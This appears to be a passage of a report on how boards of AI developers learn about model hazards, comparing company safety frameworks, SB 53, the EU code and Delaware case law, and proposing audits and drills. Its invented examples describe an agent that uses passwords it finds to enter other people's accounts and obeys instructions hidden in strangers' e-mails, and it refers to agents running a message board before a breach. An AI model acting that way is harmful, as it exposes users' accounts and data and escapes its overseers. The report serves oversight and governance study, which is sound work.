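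Rewards can also encourage people to speak up. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where US law often gives people who report fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. In industries without such rewards, the figure was 14%. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Large payments for exposing past fraud are also a poor model for encouraging early warnings. Employees might even wait for a hazard to become more serious before reporting it.

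Evidence on rewarding early warnings inside a company is mostly anecdotal. In a story that safety researchers like to repeat, the rocket designer Wernher von Braun sent champagne to an engineer who admitted that he had probably caused a missile failure. Paying for every warning would attract trivial ones, and paying only for those that prove right would discourage people from reporting a hazard they think is 10% likely. It is better to count well-supported warnings towards promotion, even if they turn out to be wrong. The head of product should not be the only judge of which warnings were well supported.

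## What company frameworks and the law require

Most of the remedies so far are voluntary for companies, but some written duties to report hazards upwards already exist. The largest AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess severe risks from their models and who decides what to do about them. California and the European Union have added legal duties. Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, have ruled on what directors must do to stay informed.

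Many of these rules cover only disasters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. An agent that breaks into 200 accounts a month does far less harm than that, so a company still needs its own rules for most of the hazards in its register.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

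OpenAI's main rules on releases are in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. Before a release, staff test the model and send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report. If the model could make severe harm much more likely, for instance by helping a novice build a biological weapon, they also write a Safeguards Report. This covers how harm could occur, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and any notable limits to the evidence. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or their designee decides.

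The advisory group can't stop a launch, because OpenAI's leaders may decide without it. The framework says this means the group can't "filibuster". The leaders also appoint the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. It is reasonable to prevent advisers from delaying a decision forever, and useful to have one person clearly responsible. But the same clause lets a leader approve a release before the advisers have discussed the reports, and the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the board when this happens.

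The board's Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. Directors can use these powers only if they know there is something to review, and the framework doesn't guarantee them any particular report, only "visibility into processes". OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* goes further, committing company leaders to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. When OpenAI announced this in 2024, the committee's chair was a professor of machine learning, and the other three members were the head of the website Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. A briefing full of benchmark names would have been little use to at least two of those three.

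OpenAI also made promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when they allowed it to restructure. One is that directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' profits, in decisions on safety and security. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this promise the most important. It should help when directors know about a hazard and are tempted to ignore it, but it doesn't help them learn about hazards.

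The published rules on incidents are vaguer. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an OpenAI incident plan that sets out how staff judge severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". That public description doesn't mention the board, so directors can't count on hearing about a new incident. OpenAI does commit to presenting material changes in the framework to the Safety and Security Committee.

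OpenAI may soon change who decides. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", its highest level of dangerous capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and still linked to the page on the 2025 update.

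### Anthropic's board hears after the decision

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. Every three to six months, specialists write a Risk Report on the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release. They promptly send their decision, the report and the colleagues' comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors.

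Sending the comments is probably the best feature of this process, because directors can read an objection as its author wrote it. The weakness is that directors read it only after the executives have made their decision.

The board and the trust must approve a report themselves only when "marginal risk" is a major part of the argument for going ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that a dangerous model adds little danger because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. Extra approval makes sense here because a company with careless competitors could use this argument to justify almost anything.

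Anthropic also doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. It published one in August 2026 and released new versions of its leading model that autumn, but the next report could come as late as February. When a new model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis, but the policy doesn't require directors to see it before the release. The trust, unlike the board, is entitled to regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards.

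The reports are also long. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, the summary of findings is about four pages, and the section on models acting against people's intentions is more than 65. A director who reads only the summary relies on someone else to notice if it omits something important. Anthropic gives the complete report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. All of those staff received the complete report until July, when Anthropic narrowed access because some of the evidence on risk had become too sensitive to share so widely.

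Outsiders see less than insiders do, and Anthropic must arrange an external review only if the trust asks for one, or if the model is "highly capable" and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, describes "highly capable" as a very high bar.

If an employee reports that Anthropic may have broken its policy, the board hears about it in a quarterly update. If an investigation confirms the report and finds a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly. If the report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it directly.

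### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework listed three internal councils, joined by "and/or", that might approve the response when a model reached a warning level. The company has since updated the framework, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, still found it unclear which body could halt a release independently of the executives. A tester there might therefore not know where to send an objection.

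Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, is clearer about who decides. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision after staff give them test results from before and after safeguards are applied, along with a recommendation that explains why the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

| Company | What specialists write | Who decides | Who else can block or reverse it | What the board is sure to get |
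|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board | Briefings on safety tests for major releases |
| Anthropic | Risk Report every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | The report and staff comments, after the decision |
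| Google DeepMind (2025) | Response plan at a warning level | One or more internal councils | Unclear | No specific report |
| Microsoft (2025) | Test results and a recommendation | Executive officers or delegates | Not specified | General oversight, no specific report |

None of the four companies' frameworks commits to giving every voting member the specialists' findings a fixed number of days before each release. The companies may do so in practice, since a published framework is a minimum and leaves out most internal procedure. G42, one of their peers, makes an unusually specific promise of a board report at least every six months, even if six months is too long.

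### How outsiders graded the frameworks

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025. Researchers at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

The median score on governance, which includes who decides, who challenges the decision and what the board oversees, was 20%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 75% if it copied the best existing answer to every question. It might take its rule on risk officers from one company and its rule on transparency from another. The 55-point gap between the two scores was the largest in any area. That is fairly encouraging, because a company can copy a reporting rule much more easily than it can invent a reliable test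 for deception.

The biggest omission was an executive whose main job is managing risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, three companies scored 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the other eight scored zero. Without such a person, an executive who also has a product to launch may be the one responsible for telling the board about a hazard.

The scores measure what companies have written, so a company that tells its board everything but publishes nothing would score badly. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They used a standard that SaferAI itself had proposed in work by Campos and colleagues, so companies that manage risk differently may lose marks. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and OpenAI has added its governance framework.

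For the *AI Safety Index*, seven expert reviewers graded nine companies in July 2026, using 37 indicators. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. These grades cover company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers, so readers can learn little from them about what directors hear. The institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, publishes the average grades but keeps each reviewer's marks confidential.

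The institute's first recommendation is that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would stop someone eager to launch a model from overruling the people who studied its hazards. But the group can be wrong, and someone has to be accountable for the decision. OpenAI's leaders also choose the group's members, and they would have more reason to pick agreeable people if the group had a veto.

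OpenAI could let the chief executive keep the final decision and still get much of the benefit by sending every override, with the group's recommendation attached, to the board's committee before the release. It should do the same whenever leaders decide without the group. Directors would then know about the disagreement while they could still act on it, and this would delay the release by perhaps a day.

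### California's anonymous channel

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and face penalties of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The SaferAI researchers note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty may discourage precise promises, because a company is more likely to break a promise to tell its board within a day than a vague promise of "visibility".

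The act also added section 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code, which requires these developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

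The monthly update partly addresses the problem of warnings being raised and then dropped. An executive who answered a warning only by saying that testing has to move quickly would still have to explain each month what the investigation had found. The exception for accused officers also matters, because an employee is unlikely to report a chief executive who will be among the first to read the report.

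The channel is narrow, though. A salesperson who hears from a customer that a model helped someone plan an attack is probably not a covered employee. The tester of the invented agent might be covered but would have nothing to report, because stolen passwords and deleted invoices don't meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. Disclosures also go to officers and directors, not the governance committee, so a research lead or lawyer who votes on releases may never see one. The law doesn't require the directors to discuss what they receive, either.

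A quarter is also a long time for an AI developer. If disclosures arrive at random and the company shares them every 91 days, the average wait is about six and a half weeks and the longest is three months. If a committee votes three weeks after a disclosure, there is a 23% chance (21/91) that the directors will have heard about it. If someone at OpenAI had used such a channel in late May 2026 to report the agents' message board, the directors would have had about an even chance of hearing about it before the break-in at Hugging Face.

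The same act gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. State officials could therefore learn of an incident weeks before the company has to share an employee's warning about it with its own directors.

Sharing disclosures in quarterly batches helps hide who wrote them, since a report that reaches executives the morning after a test points to the tester. It also gives managers time to check whether an accusation is true. But the law sets only a minimum, so a company can share a disclosure immediately when it bears on a coming vote and keep the rest for the quarterly batch. If immediate sharing would reveal who wrote the disclosure, the channel's manager can ask the author first.

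### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models. In its eighth commitment, signatories agree to define who at every level of the company is responsible for "systemic risk", the code's term for large-scale harm from these models.

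The code divides the work much as the three lines model does. Executives who run research or products own the resulting risks. At least one other executive, with no responsibility for research or products, supports and monitors them. Somebody else, such as the head of internal audit, gives assurance that the process works. A committee of the "management body in its supervisory function" (the board, in most companies) or another suitable independent body oversees all of this. At the invented company, the head of product could own the risk from the agent's use of passwords, but an executive with no responsibility for research or products would have to monitor how the company manages it.

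Signatories may meet the commitment with this exact division or another that suits their structure. They must also give the responsible people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. Having an overseer who can't see the test results would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

The commitment also covers risk culture. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include leaders who explain the framework to staff, employees who can challenge decisions, and internal reporting channels that staff use, with managers acting on the reports. Another example is an anonymous survey showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. OpenAI's board could learn more from such a survey, run before and after the dismissals of October 2026, than from the company's account or the dismissed researchers' letter. But these are only examples, so a signatory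 could meet the commitment without a survey.

The commitment gives no deadline for telling the board's committee about a new hazard. However, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign, citing legal uncertainty. OpenAI has given oversight under the code to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in Europe, but its Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI may therefore have to report the same hazard to both boards, and its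 public framework doesn't specify which hazard reports the Irish board receives.

### What Delaware's courts expect of directors

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines when shareholders can sue their directors for failing to oversee the company. The leading case is *Caremark* (1996), about a health care company that had paid roughly $250 million after accusations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists. The state's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors are liable if they set up no such system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. Carelessness isn't enough to make them liable, and the *Caremark* judge called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

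For two decades nearly all such lawsuits failed early, until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream. In 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. Tests had found listeria in its factories in the preceding years and managers knew, but the board's minutes showed no sign that anyone had told the directors. They had instead received some favourable news about food safety. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule that managers must report on it.

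Blue Bell's directors argued that the company followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court did not accept this as an effort to oversee food safety, and it let the lawsuit go ahead. The court reasoned that safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board itself needed a way to monitor it.

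In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. According to the shareholders, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and no regular process brought employees' safety complaints to the directors. Managers reported to the board mainly on production and revenue. The shareholders alleged that after the first crash, the directors treated it mainly as a public relations problem and let the aircraft keep flying. The court allowed the shareholders to pursue claims that the board had no reporting system for safety and that it had ignored a clear warning.

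Neither case went to trial. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so no judge found that the directors had acted in bad faith. Blue Bell's case settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

The SolarWinds lawsuit shows how little the law may require of directors. Hackers used the company's software to get into its customers' systems, an attack that became public in December 2020. A board committee had received a briefing on cybersecurity, but shareholders sued, alleging that the full board never discussed the subject in more than two years before the attack. The court dismissed the lawsuit in 2022 because poor communication between a committee and its board did not amount to bad faith. Directors who want to know about hazards should aim well above that standard.

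In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the court held that officers, like directors, must watch for warning signs in their own area and report serious ones upwards. A head of safety who knowingly withheld a finding could in principle face a claim, though again only for bad faith.

The reasoning in *Marchand* would probably extend to a company that sells only AI models, since a dangerous model could ruin it as contaminated ice cream nearly ruined Blue Bell. But the successful claims have mostly involved safety rules or other laws that the company had to follow. In 2009 the court refused to hold Citigroup's directors responsible for missing the danger in mortgage investments, because it treated that danger as ordinary business risk. A model that flatters its users breaks no obvious law, so a board that never heard about sycophancy might be in the same position as Citigroup's. SB 53 and the AI Act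 create legal duties around some of the worst hazards, so directors can less easily defend themselves by saying they didn't know about those.

These cases also give boards a self-interested reason to keep good records. The minutes that Blue Bell's shareholders obtained didn't mention any discussion of food safety, so the court inferred that the board had not discussed it. A board that spends an hour on a hazard but records only "product update received" will look as if it never discussed the hazard. But a company can collect minutes and slide decks for its lawyers without anyone understanding them. The courts ask whether directors tried to stay informed and don't test whether they could explain the hazard.

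### Banks and their risk reports

Bank regulators ask for much more. During the 2008 financial crisis, many banks could not quickly calculate how much they would lose if another bank failed, because the figures were in separate systems. In 2013 the Basel Committee responded with the principles known as BCBS 239. Under these principles, reports to a bank's board must be accurate, cover all material risks and be clear enough for their readers. Boards have to decide what they need to know and tell managers when the reports fall short. Banks should report more often in a crisis, and should test beforehand whether they can produce accurate figures that fast.

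An AI developer could adopt most of this without much change. Its board could, for example, ask for a monthly list of new kinds of misbehaviour and a same-day report on any escape from a test environment. It could then request a same-day report without warning, to see whether the safety team can produce one. In the summer of 2026, several teams at OpenAI each knew part of what the agents were doing. Banks had roughly the same problem with their loans in 2008.

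The Basel Committee expected the world's largest banks to comply with its principles by January 2016, but its November 2023 progress report found that only two of 31 banks fully complied with all of them, and that no principle was fully in place at every bank. Many of the other banks were close to full compliance, so the count overstates their shortcomings, and old computer systems left over from mergers explain part of the delay. AI developers are younger and have fewer old systems, but they have to report on kinds of behaviour that had no name until recently, which is harder than reporting on something as familiar as a loan.

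Under one of the principles, a bank should send its risk reports to the people who need them, keep the reports confidential, and check from time to time that those people receive them promptly. SB 53 does not require a similar check at an AI company, where a director may not have opened the report.

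## Testing whether hazards reach every member

An AI company could log who opens each report, but the log would show only that someone had clicked on a file. In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009) studied 1,196 alerts about seriously abnormal scans that software sent to doctors at a veterans' hospital in Houston and its clinics. The software recorded which alerts the doctors opened. Four weeks later, 7.3% of the opened alerts had not led to any follow-up, such as another test or a call to the patient, compared with 9.7% of the unopened alerts. Chance could explain the difference.

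Doctors could also read a scan report without clicking on its alert, so some "unopened" results had been read. But when an alert went to two doctors, the odds that nobody followed it up roughly doubled, perhaps because each doctor left it to the other. The same could happen with a committee paper, which goes to seven people.

Signatures are not much better evidence that members know the hazards. People who join clinical trials normally sign a form that explains the risks, but *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies and found that only 55% of participants could name at least one risk. Some of the studies questioned people months or years later, so part of the problem was forgetting, which also happens to committee members.

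Minutes don't show how many members understood a hazard, since "noted the risk" could mean that seven did or two, so someone has to test members to find out what they know. Minutes and logs are still worth keeping, because a member who never received a paper can't have understood it.

### Tracing a finding to the vote

One test is to follow a single finding through the company's files. The auditor picks a finding at random from the specialists' own test logs or bug tracker, because starting with the risk register would miss any hazard that was never entered there. The auditor asks the person who made the finding what it meant, then looks for every later mention and records its date, wording and recipients. At the company with the password-using agent, the trace might look like this.

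| Date | What the auditor finds (invented) |
|---|---|
| 8 April | The login filter stops working for three hours. An engineer restarts it and records the failure |
| 15 April | The filter fails again, and the engineer tells the head of engineering |
| 16 April | The head of engineering orders a repair. Nobody updates the register |
| 20 April | Members receive a briefing that predicts 200 events a month "with the login filter on" |
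| 28 April | The committee votes to release the agent with deletion switched off |

Nobody passed the news on after 16 April. What the briefing said was accurate, but members had no reason to ask how often the filter was off. The auditor should also ask the briefing's author whether the failures would have changed the recommendation, since many findings don't need to reach the committee.

Tracing a single finding shows little about whether other findings reach the committee. If the company loses one serious finding in five, an auditor who traces five findings has a 67% chance of catching at least one loss, and an auditor who traces ten has an 89% chance. Tracing can't catch a hazard that nobody wrote down. The auditor can partly make up for this by asking each tester what they would most like the committee to know, and then checking whether the committee knows it.

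### Asking members one at a time

Before the interviews, the auditor and the specialists agree which hazards matter for the vote. For each hazard, they write down what a correct answer must include: what could happen and to whom, roughly how likely and how bad it would be, and which safeguards are working today.

An interviewer then questions each member alone for 15 minutes, after the briefing but before the vote. Members answer without notes. The interviewer starts with an open question, such as "What could go wrong with this agent?", and asks about particular hazards only if the member leaves them out. The interviews are private because members of a group could learn from the first good answer, and they all take place on one day so that members can't discuss the questions in between. Two people mark the answers separately, without seeing the members' names.

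Suppose the interviewer asks seven members about five hazards and gets 28 right answers out of 35.

| Hazard (invented) | Members who could state it |
|---|---|
| Enters other people's accounts with passwords it finds | 7 of 7 |
| Sends some e-mails twice | 7 of 7 |
| Makes errors in spreadsheets | 6 of 7 |
| Attaches the wrong customer's files | 6 of 7 |
| Obeys instructions hidden in e-mails from strangers | 2 of 7 |

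The average is a respectable 80%, but five of the seven members don't know that the agent might obey an instruction a stranger hides in an e-mail, such as "forward the latest contracts to this address". Those five could approve the agent without the support of the two who understood the danger.

If the seven wrong answers had been spread evenly, five or six members would have known each hazard and the average would still have been 80%. The auditor therefore has to report the lowest score for any hazard next to the average, as in "80% overall, lowest 2 of 7". Results on real tests can be uneven too. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, people averaged 6.81 out of 8 on a test about a consent form, but their results varied by question.

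The lowest individual score matters too, because one member may have missed the last three hazards in the table. Small changes in the average matter much less, since a rise from 80% to 86% would be two more right answers.

The auditor should tell the five members about the hidden instructions before they vote. Someone should also rewrite that part of the briefing, since it is probably badly written if five of seven readers misunderstood it.

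### A timed exercise

The company can simulate an incident to test how quickly news reaches members in an emergency, since interviews only show what members know after the company has had weeks to tell them. Someone feeds a false alert into the monitoring software, and observers record how long each person takes to hear of it and what they do. One organiser sits with the on-call staff, ready to end the exercise if a real alert arrives.

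The exercise should begin with a raw alert rather than a summary, because staff may not recognise what the alert shows, as seems to have happened at OpenAI on 27 June. It should be timed until the committee has made a decision and every voting member can explain what happened and what harm might follow.

In a hypothetical test, an alert at 14:10 on a Tuesday shows the agent entering a real customer's account. The on-call engineer pauses the agent at 14:31, within the company's 30-minute limit. The head of safety hears at 17:50. The committee's chair hears at 9:15 the next morning, although the company's rules require notice the same day. Members vote at 15:00 to keep the agent paused, but three of them believe that it only tried to log in, and nobody corrects them until 16:30. The pause took 21 minutes and an informed decision took 26 hours and 20 minutes, so a company that timed only the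 pause would have missed the delay in informing the committee.

Public health agencies have run tests of this kind. Dausey, Chandra and colleagues (2007) tested whether a doctor with an urgent case could reach someone trained to deal with it, in *Improving and Enhancing Telephone-based Disease Surveillance Systems in Local Health Departments*. They drew a random sample of US health departments, balanced by region and population, and replaced those that declined. The directors of the 74 departments that took part agreed not to warn their staff. Callers then posed as doctors or nurses with an urgent case of infectious disease to report.

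RAND's *Live Operators Crucial Factor for Public Health Department Disease-Reporting Hotlines* (2008) describes 596 calls to health departments. Callers took 63 minutes on average to reach a trained professional, and the longest wait was 16 hours and 43 minutes. Only 31% of departments consistently met the federal guideline of 30 minutes, and nearly 40% had at least one call that never reached the right person.

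The test calls also exposed bad advice, which measuring response times alone would have missed. HealthDay's *Local Health Agencies Faulted on Bioterror Response Times* reports that in an earlier round, 91% of the agencies called back within half an hour. But one health worker, after hearing the classic symptoms of bubonic plague, told the caller to "go back to sleep" because nobody else had reported a case.

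*Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes 73 visits to emergency departments and clinics by actors pretending to have bird flu. Staff gave the actor a mask and an isolation room in 60% of the drills, and told the infection-control team, or planned to, in 55%. Four in five asked about recent travel, but only one in ten asked on arrival about contact with sick birds, the supposed source of the infection. Staff at an AI company could similarly miss a new hazard by watching for a repeat of last year's incident.

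### Internal audit at AI companies

The people who wrote the briefing shouldn't run these tests, and neither should the head of product or the chair. Internal auditors are the obvious candidates. In a December 2025 paper, Gomez and colleagues proposed how developers of the most advanced models could set up an internal audit team. They drew on auditing standards and published research rather than data from the companies, so the paper offers no evidence that the proposals work.

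A company has to choose who conducts its audits, how often, what the auditors are allowed to see, and what they examine. They can examine the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and incident response), or how the company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues say an audit of decision-making aims to check that the right people make the right decisions with the right information. This kind of audit is the cheapest of the three because it relies mostly on interviews and documents.

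Auditors may approve tidy procedures while the safeguards they describe are failing. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but had not fixed known weaknesses in its software. Tracing hazards from the test logs onward gives some protection against this.

Employees make knowledgeable auditors and can handle secret material, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Auditors who have just left the safety team might even be checking their own work, unless the company makes them wait first. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs the company to share sensitive information, and it may also hope to sell the company other services.

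Gomez and colleagues find the most flexibility when a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists. This arrangement would suit the three tests well. The chief auditor could do the tracing, which requires secret files, and an outsider could interview the members, who may find it easier to admit ignorance to a stranger.

Gomez and colleagues consider a yearly audit suitable for governance because reporting lines change slowly. They add reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Members' knowledge goes out of date much faster than reporting lines do, so the interviews should take place before every major release. Seven interviews take under two hours, whereas each audit in the paper's sample plan takes 80 to 100 days.

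Under professional standards, auditors can see any record and question any employee they need to. The main risk the paper raises about this access is security, because an auditor who can see a model's inner workings could leak them. It suggests secure rooms and time-limited access. It also classes board minutes with organisation charts and policies, as evidence of how a company intends to govern itself. To learn what happens in practice, auditors need interviews and incident records. If they can't get these, they should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance.

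The board approves the audit plan and receives the findings. Gomez and colleagues warn that few people understand both auditing and AI, and that frequent audits take safety staff away from their work.

It isn't clear that existing audits test whether executives understand a model's hazards. Microsoft's framework refers to "independent internal audit", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it only half marks because the auditors might only be checking that staff follow the procedure. Such an auditor would confirm that executives had received the test results but would not ask them what the results meant.

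### Coaching and the fear of written proof

If members expect a test, someone will probably prepare them for it. This is partly good, since a member who has memorised that the agent obeys strangers' e-mails knows about that hazard. It becomes a problem when members learn only five sentences, or when the head of product coaches them.

The interviewer can make memorised answers less useful by asking about a new situation: "A customer's accountant gets an e-mail from someone she doesn't know, and the agent reads it first. What might happen?" The auditor can also vary the hazards and keep the date of the exercise secret, though secrecy is hard to guarantee. Kyaw and colleagues admit that some staff may have learned of the drills in advance, and each facility's coordinator had received a page of information about bird flu, but four in ten drills still failed. Members will have less reason to cheat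 if their scores don't affect their pay or their seats.

Lawyers may have a different objection, that testing creates records that could be used against the company. If the agent forwards a customer's contracts to a thief, the customer's lawyers could ask for test results showing that five of seven committee members had never understood the hazard.

The worry that a low test score could be used against directors in court is reasonable, but it applies mainly to companies that do nothing about the result. Under Delaware's good-faith standard, a low score followed by a correction before the vote would probably help the directors, while one that everyone ignored would rightly look terrible. The company could try to put the results under legal privilege, but they would be less useful because fewer people could read them.

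A better precaution is to tell each member their own result in conversation and organize the written record by hazard, with the date the remaining members were told about each one. The company should decide beforehand how long to keep the interview notes, because destroying them once a lawsuit is likely could be illegal.

### Do exercises and audits improve communication?

No published study appears to have measured whether members of AI governance committees know their models' hazards, or whether testing the members helps. The evidence comes from other fields, mostly medicine.

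An intensive care unit provides the closest parallel, because researchers there measured what each person understood. *Improving communication in the ICU using daily goals* reports that fewer than 10% of the junior doctors and nurses in a 16-bed unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital understood the day's goals for their patients. After the unit introduced a form that listed the goals, more than 95% did, and the average stay fell from 2.2 days to 1.1. The 2003 study had no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the improvement, especially the shorter stays. The form probably helped more than the measuring did, but the unit needed the measuring to discover how badly it needed a form.

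A test message can also teach people something. The review *Communication about environmental health risks* describes a controlled trial in which an automated system phoned residents who might have to shelter from a chemical spill. Afterwards, 71% of those it called knew which agency to contact, compared with 11% of those it didn't call. But only 26% of the people who got the call returned the final questionnaire, and they may have been the ones who listened.

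There is much more evidence on audits, but the results are less dramatic. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 292 randomised trials in which someone measured health workers' performance and told them the results. This raised the share of cases in which they did the right thing by an average of 6.2 percentage points compared with no feedback (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2), though the median improvement was only 2.7 points. Most of the trials concerned prescribing or ordering tests, so the figures may not carry over to a committee. If they did, a gain of 6.2 points would add about two right answers to the invented committee's 28.

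Feedback worked better when people saw their own results rather than their team's, which is a reason to tell each member privately how they did. It also worked better when it came with a specific plan for improvement. The reviewers were surprised to find that repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, so a company shouldn't assume that monthly testing would help members more than testing before each release.

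Evidence on discussion exercises is more limited. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, found 13 studies of exercises in which ambulance crews and others talk through a disaster. Only one was a randomised trial. Ten measured what participants thought of the exercise and ten measured what they learned, but just two measured whether they behaved differently at work afterwards. *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings* is typical in that it reported that participants felt readier to handle an outbreak but did not test whether they were.

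Exercises are more clearly useful for finding faults. When the press office of South Korea's disease control agency rehearsed a crisis, its briefings ran fairly smoothly, but it found that it needed to improve its staffing and the way it refined urgent messages, according to *Implementation of Risk Communication Tabletop Exercise and Areas for Improvement*. But faults can remain after they're found. In the bird flu drills of 2026, the typical patient waited 2 minutes for a mask and 11 for an isolation room, about as long as in New York City's earlier rounds of drills.
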